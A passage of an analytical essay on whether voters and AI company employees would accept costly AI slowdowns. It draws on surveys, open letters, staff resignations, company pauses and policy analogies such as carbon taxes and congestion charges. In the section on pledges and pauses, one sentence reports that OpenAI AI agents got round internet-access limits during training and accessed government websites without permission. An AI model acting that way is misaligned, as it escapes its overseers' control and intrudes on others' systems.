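People who want their country to lead in AI may still be willing to share control of it. In spring 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. But the survey also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Of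 those who chose some kind of institution or none at all, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

Valuing American leadership did little to turn people against multinational control, while fear of China mattered more. The researchers' estimates imply that someone who rated American leadership five points higher had about 40% higher odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership, whereas someone five points more concerned about Chinese leadership had about two and a half times the odds. So an American who simply wants her country to do well may be open to an international body, but one who fears China is more likely to want Americans in control.

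These answers are only limited evidence of support for international control. A public-private partnership could be entirely American, and a multinational one could include only the United States and its allies, without China. The question was also about who should run powerful AI, so people who chose a partnership may have expected it to build such systems quickly.

The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as a lack of opinion, which is reasonable, since few people have thought about the subject. But some respondents may have meant it literally. Someone who trusts nobody to operate an AI that surpasses humans has a good reason to support a ban on building one.

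### Agreements with many members

In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China to choose between international agreements on AI. The agreements varied at random in how many countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who led the drafting, how strong the enforcement was, and which problem they addressed.

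Broad participation mattered most. People also preferred the United Nations to lead, ahead of the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together, and they liked agreements with some means of enforcement. These results from summer 2024 are preliminary, but they resemble those on climate agreements, where people also preferred more countries to take part. In the seven-country experiment, it made little difference whether AI rules were international. Taken together, these findings suggest that people may care more about how many countries follow the rules than about whether the rules are international.

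People's preference for UN leadership suggests that they didn't want a rival country to write the rules. They may also have wanted fairness, since any single country could write rules that suited its own companies.

However, none of the agreements required respondents to give anything up. Someone could prefer 160 members to 40 without being willing to wait a day longer for a new medicine. The experiment also varied the number of member countries without naming them. Emissions are a rough measure of how much a country's membership in a climate agreement matters, and countries differ even more in their importance to an AI agreement. Gallego and colleagues note that the six countries they surveyed account for over 75% of global investment in AI development. An agreement among those six alone could do far more to slow AI than one among 160 others, though respondents would presumably have preferred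 the larger one if they judged by the number of members.

### Does a wider community mean greater willingness?

A sacrifice that protects all of humanity protects far more people than one that protects a single country, so people who think of humanity as their community should apparently accept larger sacrifices. About 23 people live outside the United States for every person in it. If a slowdown made everyone in the world safer by the same amount, an American who valued a foreigner's safety only a tenth as much as a compatriot's should still value the total benefit abroad more than twice as much as the benefit at home.

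People who care about all of humanity also have less reason to worry that constraints would make the United States lose ground to China. Americans would lose something that Chinese people would gain, so a person who cared equally about both would not see an overall loss. That person could still object if they thought China would use AI more dangerously or treat people worse.

This argument assumes that people add up a little concern for each of billions of strangers. The experiments give reasons to doubt that. People in 42 nations cooperated more with compatriots when only one other person was involved, and those who felt closest to humanity did hardly any more work for a charity than others did. So a small, close group can get more from its members than a vast one, even if the vast one has much more to gain.

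A larger community is also harder to monitor. Ruth, the bookkeeper, would soon hear if the firm down the road was still using a forbidden tool, but she can't know what a Chinese company is training. AI is easier to monitor than carbon emissions in one respect, because inspectors would only have to check the few countries and companies able to build the most powerful models, but inspection would still fail if one of them refused to let the inspectors in.

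Distrust may be a greater obstacle than a lack of fellow feeling. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter values a joint pause at 10 and a pause that China secretly breaks at −5, compared with no pause at all. If *p* is the chance that China complies, she should support the agreement if

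10 × *p* − 5 × (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/3

If she thinks the chance is 20%, she will refuse. A campaign that made her care more about humanity might raise the value of a joint pause from 10 to 15, but she would still refuse, because *p* would have to be above 25%. If inspections convinced her that the chance was 60%, she would accept without caring any more about humanity than before.

An opponent could reply that inspections might fail, and that people who distrust China may distrust the inspectors too. The 74% answered a question about trusting the Chinese Communist Party, so nobody knows how many of them would accept an agreement that didn't rely on trust. Among those who would, a patriotic case might work better than an appeal to humanity. The case would be that a pause protects Americans from an AI catastrophe, and that inspections protect them from losing the race during the pause.

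## When the community is an AI company

A slowdown would first affect the people who build AI, and most of them work for companies that would lose from it. They know more about the technology than the public does, and their employers need them too much to ignore them. But their pay, friendships and reputations depend on the companies they would be holding back. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development, though very few are known to have made a large sacrifice for that purpose.

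### Loyalty to the company and loyalty to its mission

Organisational identification is social identification with one's employer. The psychologists Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth measured it partly by asking people whether they say "we" when they talk about the organisation and whether criticism of it feels like a personal insult. An OpenAI engineer could score high because she likes her colleagues and is proud of ChatGPT, even if she has no view about what AI should do for the world.

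She could also care about the company's professed mission of making AI benefit everyone, and think that OpenAI is the wrong company to pursue it. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes a case in which loyalty to the mission and loyalty to the company would conflict. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. An engineer loyal to the mission should welcome that outcome, but one loyal to the company would feel that her side had lost.

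In daily work, loyalty to the mission and loyalty to the company are hard to tell apart, because anyone can argue that the mission needs the company to win. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people inside the companies see the dangers clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Someone who reasons this way trains the same models as a colleague who only wants to beat OpenAI. A law that slowed every developer equally would reveal the difference, because it would remove the first person's reason for racing but not the second's.

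### A constraint that costs the company 100

Suppose a constraint would cost an AI company 100 and give the world 1,000, of which the company's staff would receive 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the staff own the whole company, so they bear the full cost of 100.

Two staff members can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the constraint, because they count different people's gains and losses. If one counts only her colleagues, she sees a gain of 1 and a loss of 100 and opposes the constraint, while a staff member who counts everyone equally supports it because the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 100.

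Most people are somewhere in between. Let *w* be the value someone puts on a gain to an outsider, compared with the same gain to a colleague. She should support the constraint if

1 + 999 × *w* − 100 > 0, or *w* > 0.099

An employee can therefore care nine times as much about a colleague as about a stranger and still support the constraint. If outside investors own four-fifths of the company, the staff lose only 20 and the investors lose the other 80, so the threshold falls to about 0.02. Large AI companies do have many outside investors, so strong loyalty to colleagues alone doesn't explain why staff would oppose a constraint this valuable.

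Self-interest would lead to the same opposition. If the company has 1,000 equal owners, each loses 0.1 and gains 0.001. An employee's opposition therefore doesn't show that she is loyal. Objecting on her colleagues' behalf after selling her own shares would be better evidence of loyalty.

The 1,000 also depends on what an employee believes. She may think that a constraint on her company alone would let a careless competitor take the lead and leave the world 200 worse off. In that case, the more she cares about strangers, the more firmly she should oppose it. Evidence that the competitor would also slow down might change her mind, but appeals to humanity would not.

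### Lower pay for work that people value

Some people accept less money for work they believe in. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared different job offers made to the same young biologist. Comparing offers made to different people can hide any tradeoff between pay and freedom, because able scientists tend to get more of both. Employers that let researchers take part in open science, for example by publishing their results, tended to offer noticeably lower salaries.

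Vanessa Burbano (2016) tested a different kind of value in experiments on online labour markets. She told randomly chosen workers that the employer was socially responsible, and they were willing to work for less than the others. The jobs were short and the workers didn't know the employer, so they hadn't had time to become loyal to it.

A researcher who turned down a higher salary elsewhere to work for the AI company she thought most careful would be making the same kind of sacrifice, but not for a slowdown. If a company's mission makes people willing to work for less, the company can afford to hire more of them and may develop AI faster.

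These studies concern what people want before they start a job and don't address how the job then changes them. Someone who thinks it wrong to build powerful AI is unlikely to apply to OpenAI, so the staff differ from the public on their first day. Afterwards they make friends at work, acquire shares and hear the company's arguments every week. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, and that it could help justify pushing ahead. But the job can also make people more afraid of AI, since they see what new models can do before anyone else.

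A survey of current staff can't separate these effects. Suppose 30 of 100 recruits want a slowdown, and over the next year 15 of those 30 leave because they are worried. If everyone else stays and nobody changes their mind, the share who want a slowdown still falls from 30% to about 18%, and it would look as if working at the company had reassured people. To separate the effects, researchers would have to question people when they received their offers and again a year later, including those who had left and those who had turned the job down.

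### Four ways to object

Staff who disagree with their employer can do several things about it, which differ greatly in what they cost.

| Act | What it usually costs | A 2026 example |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter | A few minutes, and perhaps a manager's goodwill | The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Dissenting openly while staying | Strained relations and a risk to promotion | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic |
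| Resigning | Salary, colleagues and access to the research | Alex Turner of Google DeepMind |
| Leaving before shares vest | Part of the pay for work already done | Jacob Coxon of Anthropic |

The order is only rough. An immigrant whose visa depends on her job may risk more by signing a letter than a rich colleague does by resigning, especially if he has another job offer.

#### Google and Project Maven

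In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company's AI helped analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

The employees were asking their own company to give up revenue for the sake of people outside it, and it did. But the contract was tiny by Google's standards, and most of the signatories risked little. Google also dropped the promise about weapons in 2025 and signed a new deal with the Pentagon in 2026. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), the safety researcher Alex Turner first rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, a 25-page alternative.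 The deal went ahead, and he resigned because he thought it lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

#### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The largest employee revolt at an AI company was in defence of its chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned as chief executive within five days.

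In the letter, the staff wrote that the board had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to put the mission first, which makes the remark less strange, but the staff cited it as a sign that the board was unfit.

Many of the employees who signed the letter may have believed that the mission depended on Altman and on keeping the team together. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, so they risked less by threatening to leave than it seemed. Loyalty, money and belief in the mission were all reasons to sign, and the signatures can't show which mattered most or whether employees chose the company over the mission. They do show that staff can overrule a board in less than a week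 if nearly all of them act together. Staff who wanted a slowdown could use the same threat, though they would need nearly as many colleagues to join them.

#### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". They argued that without effective government oversight of these companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (quoted in South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They asked the companies to support open criticism and to stop making agreements that forbid staff to criticise them over risks, The Hill reported.

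Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who gave their names, had already taken a large financial risk. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares. He seems to have kept the money, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused. This is probably the clearest case of someone at an AI company being willing to give up a lot of money to speak freely.

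### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

By July 2026, staff could call for the means to slow down without opposing their employers. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down or pause.

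A copy of the list saved on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). The number had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Many signatories were very senior, including Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the early signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

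| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

LinkedIn headcounts are inexact, and the Google figure is probably too high for DeepMind, because some of the signatories work elsewhere in Google. The count also dates from the first day. More importantly, those who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed. Some staff may not have heard of the statement in time, and Zvi thinks its organisers focused on senior people. Still, the share who signed is far lower than the nine in ten who signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023, though that letter concerned an emergency in which their own jobs were at stake.

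The companies responded differently to the petition, so the differences between them don't show that Anthropic's staff are five times as worried as DeepMind's. Anthropic said it supported the petition, and its chief executive signed it, so employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. OpenAI also endorsed it, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to control its pace. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply.

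Signing was probably most awkward at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day the name of Meta's chief scientist appeared on the statement, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The 62 people from Meta on the first day's list may therefore be better evidence that people are willing to make a sacrifice than the 533 from Anthropic. An Anthropic employee could have signed out of loyalty to the company, concern for the world or both.

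Almost a quarter of the people who signed on the first day withheld their names, even though two of the largest employers had endorsed the statement. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

### What signing a letter says about the signer

The statement's cautious wording helps explain who signed it. Amodei had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, but he signed this statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

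Some signatories want much more than the statement asks for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, signed but said she was not in favour of stopping. They could all agree on the statement, but we can't tell from the number of signatures how many would accept an actual slowdown.

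Interviews with people who signed the 2023 letter show how misleading such a number can be. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope that a six-month pause would happen, and several didn't think it was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

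The contributors all agreed that AI development was moving too fast. They signed the letter to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which suggests that signing can be useful even if nobody does what the letter asks. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a chance to build the first human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in their way.

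The study was a course paper, and only about a quarter of the people approached took part. But even a small sample can show that some prominent signatories didn't want what the letter asked for. The 2023 demand went further than many of its signatories would have gone, while the 2026 text was mild enough for nearly all its signatories to mean it, and some would have gone further.

The two groups also stood to lose different things. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* explains that the 2023 pause covered only the largest developers' most advanced training runs. Most of the people interviewed worked elsewhere, many of them at universities, so they were asking others to stop. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for tools that a government could one day use on them. A slowdown would delay their own projects and might lower the value of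 their shares.

That makes their request more impressive, but they are still approving only a general idea, because the statement mentions no length of delay or loss of pay. Researchers could ask the same people in a confidential survey whether they would accept a six-month stop that cut the value of their shares by a fifth, both if every competitor also stopped and if their company stopped alone. The difference between their answers would show how much of their support depends on competitors stopping too.

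Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, criticised the statement for "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the recent break-ins, while some signatories meant the end of civilisation. Zvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and justified, because a blunter text would have lost signatures. Both may be right, since the more a statement leaves out to win senior signatories, the less it commits them to when constraints become burdensome.

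### Pledges to pause, and pauses

An AI company can promise to stop development under certain conditions, or it can actually stop. Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026 and announced a delay that November.

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The company had said it would unilaterally pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

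Nine months later, the company put off training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted stronger safeguards first, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

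By that description, Anthropic did not have much of a lead, so its new policy probably left it free to keep training. The company seems to have done voluntarily what it had stopped promising to do. The delay is better evidence than the old pledge that the company was willing to bear a cost, because a promise costs nothing until its conditions are met. But a voluntary delay ends whenever the leadership chooses. An engineer who thought the safeguards were still inadequate in January would have to persuade the company to wait, because she could no longer point to a rule that obliged it to.

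The pledge would also have mattered most in a harder situation than the one in November. Suppose a competitor is three months ahead and Anthropic's next model isn't safe to train. The old promise required Anthropic to stop and fall further behind, but the new one apparently doesn't. A six-week delay among roughly level companies is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in that situation.

OpenAI's September pause came after security failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that one of the company's AI agents had got round limits on its internet access during training, and that others had accessed government websites without permission. The pause may have partly served to protect OpenAI from further failures and lawsuits. OpenAI did lose time, but it is hard to say how much of it the company gave up for the public's sake.

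Neither company has said that staff lost pay because of these pauses. The employees who moved to safety work may have had to give up projects they preferred, but they kept their jobs. If a delay makes their shares less valuable, they will lose money because of a decision the leadership made. Such a loss would show what employees are willing to tolerate, but tolerating a loss is easier than volunteering for one.

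### Do calls for pacing serve the leading companies?

If slower development protects the companies that are already ahead, employees who ask for it may be helping themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". He argued that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but that these costs would be unworkable for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his criticism and a reply from safety advocates, who say that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

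The reply explains why some rules should cover small models, but it doesn't make the rules any cheaper for small companies. A better answer to Sacks would be to apply the expensive requirements only to models that cost a great deal to train. *Pacing the Frontier* was about the most advanced development, which few startups can afford. A limit on that development would mainly restrict the leading companies, so not every version of pacing would benefit them.

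The list of signatories is also some evidence against the charge. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed, as did several of his colleagues. Their company is much younger than OpenAI or Google, so they have less to gain from rules that protect today's leaders. But nearly half of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic, and many of them presumably own shares in it.

The details of a company's lobbying are more revealing than its general endorsements. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. To halt the training of a model, the commerce secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work, and the order would expire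 after 45 days. The bill would also stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

A company could have honest reasons to want strong legal protection against a government that might abuse the power to shut it down. But a shutdown power this hard to use would protect Anthropic from the constraint its leaders say they want. In his November essay, Amodei asked for government authority to block training and releases. Staff who want to know whether their employer is sincere could compare that request with the text of the bills it supports.

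Critics also accuse the companies of asking the government to do what they could do themselves. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. The petition's answer was that any company that slowed down alone would lose too much to its competitors. The pauses that followed make both positions look too strong. Anthropic and OpenAI could stop some of their work for weeks, but it is not known whether either would do so for a year while a competitor carried on.

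### What staff have given up

Several people left AI companies over safety or ethics in 2026. In February, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit within days of each other (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards and said the world was in "peril". In July, Turner announced he was leaving Google DeepMind. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI's safety team, where he led work on transparency. He later argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

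Each of them gave up a well-paid job, but how much they sacrificed depends on what they already had and where they went next. Mills points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Someone with several million dollars can afford to resign on principle, so even a sincere resignation is a poor guide to what less wealthy colleagues would do.

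Coxon's case is unusual because he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. He had been there four months, and employees have to stay six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. His first shares would have vested in November, the month Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut in history.

An example with invented numbers shows what Coxon lost by leaving. Suppose a new employee gets $2.4 million in shares over four years, or $50,000 for each month of work. If he leaves after four months, he loses $200,000 that he has already earned. The other $2.2 million would have been pay for work he will never do, so he loses it only to the extent that his next job pays less. This second loss may be the larger one for Coxon, since he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

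He still had a financial interest in AI because he owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. According to a later newsletter, Zvi's *AI #195*, he pledged to donate his equity. If he does, he will have given up far more than most people who share his views.

Coxon had signed *Pacing the Frontier* about six weeks before he resigned. Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, had signed it too. He responded to the resignation by publicly agreeing that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and he stayed at the company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that loyal members of an organisation tend to complain before they leave, because they hope to improve it. Hubinger's behaviour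 fits that description, though he might also think his research does more good than a resignation would.

It is unclear which of the two did more to slow AI development. Anthropic can replace a researcher, and if only worried people leave, those who remain will be less worried on average. But Coxon's announcement got more than 115 million views. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, although calls for a slowdown by companies' chief executives also contributed. His influence seems to have come from the publicity, and forfeiting the shares probably made him more believable.

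Dissent can also work without anyone leaving. Wiblin argues that companies worry their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If he is right, a credible threat to resign gives staff some power, and each well-publicised departure makes the threat more believable. According to Ya Libnan, by late November 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Their opinions may have contributed to Anthropic's delay, but Amodei did not say so.

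There are more than 1,300 signatures, but the documented sacrifices are a handful of jobs and one forfeiture of shares. The true number is probably higher, because a person who turns down an offer from an AI company, or misses a promotion after asking to leave a project she thinks is dangerous, rarely makes the news. But some people may have quit for a better salary and mentioned safety only because it sounded nobler.

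## Whether acceptance lasts once the costs are felt

Someone who votes for a pause on AI development may turn against it after a few weeks without a tool she relies on. No government has imposed a pause long enough to show how many people would. Carbon tax votes in Washington State, a charge on Stockholm's drivers and the Covid-19 rules suggest that support can fall or rise when people face the burdens of a policy, depending partly on whether they can see its benefits. In the few cases where people lost access to AI, researchers and reporters recorded what users did but not whether they thought the loss was justified.

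### Promising more than one pays

Hypothetical bias is the tendency to promise more in a survey than one would actually pay. Researchers measure it by comparing what people say they would pay with what people pay when the money is real. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combines 462 such observations from 87 studies and finds that people overstate the amount by a factor of two. Kanya (2019) puts the overall ratio at 1.79, but the ratios in individual studies ranged from 0.7, where people paid more than others had promised, to 11.8. The surveys and the real payments also often differed in method, which may explain some of the gap.

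If people would pay only half of what they promise, the drop in support for a costly rule depends on how many promised at least twice its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown would cost each household $200 a year. In a survey, 70% say they would pay at least $200, and 45% say they would pay at least $400. If everyone would pay half of what they said, support would fall from 70% to 45%. If 65% had said at least $400, it would fall only to 65%. A pollster who asks only about $200 can't tell these cases apart.

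A law also differs from a purchase or a donation because everyone has to pay. Someone who will contribute only if others do might therefore vote for a tax but never send the government the same sum on her own. This is a reason to expect people to exaggerate their willingness to pay less in polls about laws than in polls about purchases or donations, but the voting in Washington provides little evidence that they do.

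### Washington State's carbon taxes

Voters in Washington State rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) estimates that the tax would have cost the average person $266 a year. Cascade PBS's *Poll* (2018) reports support for each proposal about a month before the vote.

| | 2016 proposal | 2018 proposal |
|---|---|---|
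| Main use of the money | Cutting the state sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5% | Clean energy and other environmental projects |
| Support in an October poll | 40% | 50% |
| Yes votes | 40.75% | 43.44% |
| Supporters' spending | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Opponents' spending | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |

The 2016 poll was almost exactly right. In the 2018 poll, 36% of respondents opposed the tax and 14% were undecided. Even if every undecided voter had voted no, the result would have been a tie, so either some supporters changed their minds or the poll, which had only 400 respondents, overstated support.

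During the 2018 election, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 3,000 Americans online. Among people with similar politics and backgrounds, support for the tax was 20 points lower in Washington than in other states. There was no such gap on eleven other environmental policies, so the researchers attribute the difference to the campaigns rather than to a general dislike of environmental policy in Washington. Washington's residents had heard months of argument about a tax they might have to pay, whereas people elsewhere were considering it only in principle.

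That figure includes the effect of good arguments as well as misleading ones. It is also uncertain, because the respondents came from a website where people do small tasks for pay. Even when weighted to match the state's voters, the Washington sample overstated the vote for the tax, though it predicted votes for Congress accurately.

If a campaign against an AI slowdown had the same effect, support for safety rules would fall from the 80% Gallup found to 60%, still a majority. Support for an immediate pause, just under two-thirds in the Bryson Gillette poll, would fall to about 45%. An AI slowdown might lose less support than a carbon tax because it wouldn't add a visible charge to every tank of petrol, but it might lose more if people feared for their jobs or their country's position against China.

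The oil industry's money can't fully explain the defeats. In 2016, supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents and still lost by a wide margin. Anderson and colleagues estimate that voters, on average, put little value on the state's plans for the revenue and did not believe the 2016 rebates would make up for higher energy prices. Political ideology explained about 90% of the differences in the vote between precincts, with conservative areas the most opposed. In the peer-reviewed version, Anderson and colleagues (2023) say only that expected energy costs explain part of the average voter's opposition.

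Many people who rejected the tax still wanted its goal. The conservation group Audubon Washington (2018) reports that in a poll taken just after the second vote, two-thirds of voters supported moving to 100% clean electricity by 2045. Among people who favoured climate action but had not voted for the tax, 71% supported the move. Clean electricity can also cost money, but the poll question doesn't seem to have included a price. Most constraints on AI would resemble the electricity target more than the tax, because their costs would reach people through later or more expensive products.

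The Washington votes show that people can withdraw support for a tax when they expect it to cost them. Neither tax took effect, so the votes don't show whether people would also withdraw support after paying.

### Stockholm's drivers paid first and voted afterwards

From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they entered or left central Stockholm on a weekday, up to a maximum of €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges – five years on*. A commuter who drove in and out at peak times paid €4 a day, which would come to €880 over a year of 220 working days. That is far more than the carbon tax would have cost the average person in Washington. People who took the train could also vote, but they paid nothing.

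Stockholm's congestion charge began with little goodwill. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes how the small Green party forced a trial through in return for supporting the national government, although the city's mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that support for the trial fell between 2004 and 2005.

Once the trial started, traffic into and out of the centre dropped by 22%. In TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, Jonas Eliasson, who helped design the scheme, says that just before the trial 34% of people expected to vote for permanent charges, and 53% did so in the referendum that September. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts earlier support at 43%, so the rise was between 10 and 19 points.

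Eliasson thinks people changed their minds because they quickly saw the benefits and found the charge less bad than they had feared. Traffic returned almost to its old level when the trial ended, so residents had seen the city with and without the charge before they voted.

Support kept growing after the referendum. *Swedish Support for Congestion Charge at All Time High* (Streetsblog NYC, 2007) reports that 67% approved of the new government's decision to bring the charge back in March 2007. Nobody had paid the charge for seven months by then, so people's tendency to favour what they are used to can't easily explain the figure. Some residents may have missed the emptier streets. Others may have followed the centre-right parties, which had opposed the charge before the election but were now reintroducing it. Some may have thought that the government should respect the vote. *The Stockholm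 congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that more than two-thirds of the population eventually supported the charge.

The order of events seems to have mattered. Edinburgh voted before its proposed congestion charge began, and a clear majority rejected it. In London, opposition was strongest before the charge started and then largely disappeared. This comparison comes from *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* by Transport & Environment, a group that favours such charges. The cities also differed in other ways, but Edinburgh's vote looks much like Washington's, since people in both places judged a price before seeing any benefit.

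### Masks and distance

People who kept apart during the Covid-19 pandemic could not see which infections they had prevented. Petherick and Goldszmidt (2021) tracked how well people followed the rules from March to December 2020, using surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries and movement data from 124 countries. Mask wearing rose steadily. Physical distancing declined, but the decline slowed over time and was interrupted by small rebounds.

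The two behaviours served the same purpose, in the same countries and under the same governments, so differences in trust or in fear of the virus can't easily explain why mask wearing rose while distancing fell. The researchers point to how demanding each behaviour is. Wearing a mask takes little effort and soon becomes a habit, while staying away from friends is hard and gets harder to bear. Mask wearing may also have risen partly because masks were scarce in many places that spring and more governments required them later.

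Many people blamed the decline in distancing on pandemic fatigue. Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, define this as a weariness that builds gradually and leaves people less motivated to follow health advice. The BMJ's *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* (2020) disputes how much it explains. Only about 20% of people in the UK with symptoms isolated themselves properly, but that share had been low throughout the pandemic, so growing fatigue can't be the cause. Many of those who didn't isolate had to leave home for work or family, or couldn't afford to lose the pay.

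People may break a rule they support because they can't afford to follow it, so disobedience is a poor measure of support. A delivery driver who goes to work with a cough may think that everyone, including himself, ought to isolate. Sick pay would do more to change his behaviour than another appeal to duty. Similarly, a small firm that keeps using a banned AI tool may agree with the ban but be unable to pay someone to do the work.

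### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month after OpenAI responded. Researchers studied how the ban affected programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and reached different conclusions.

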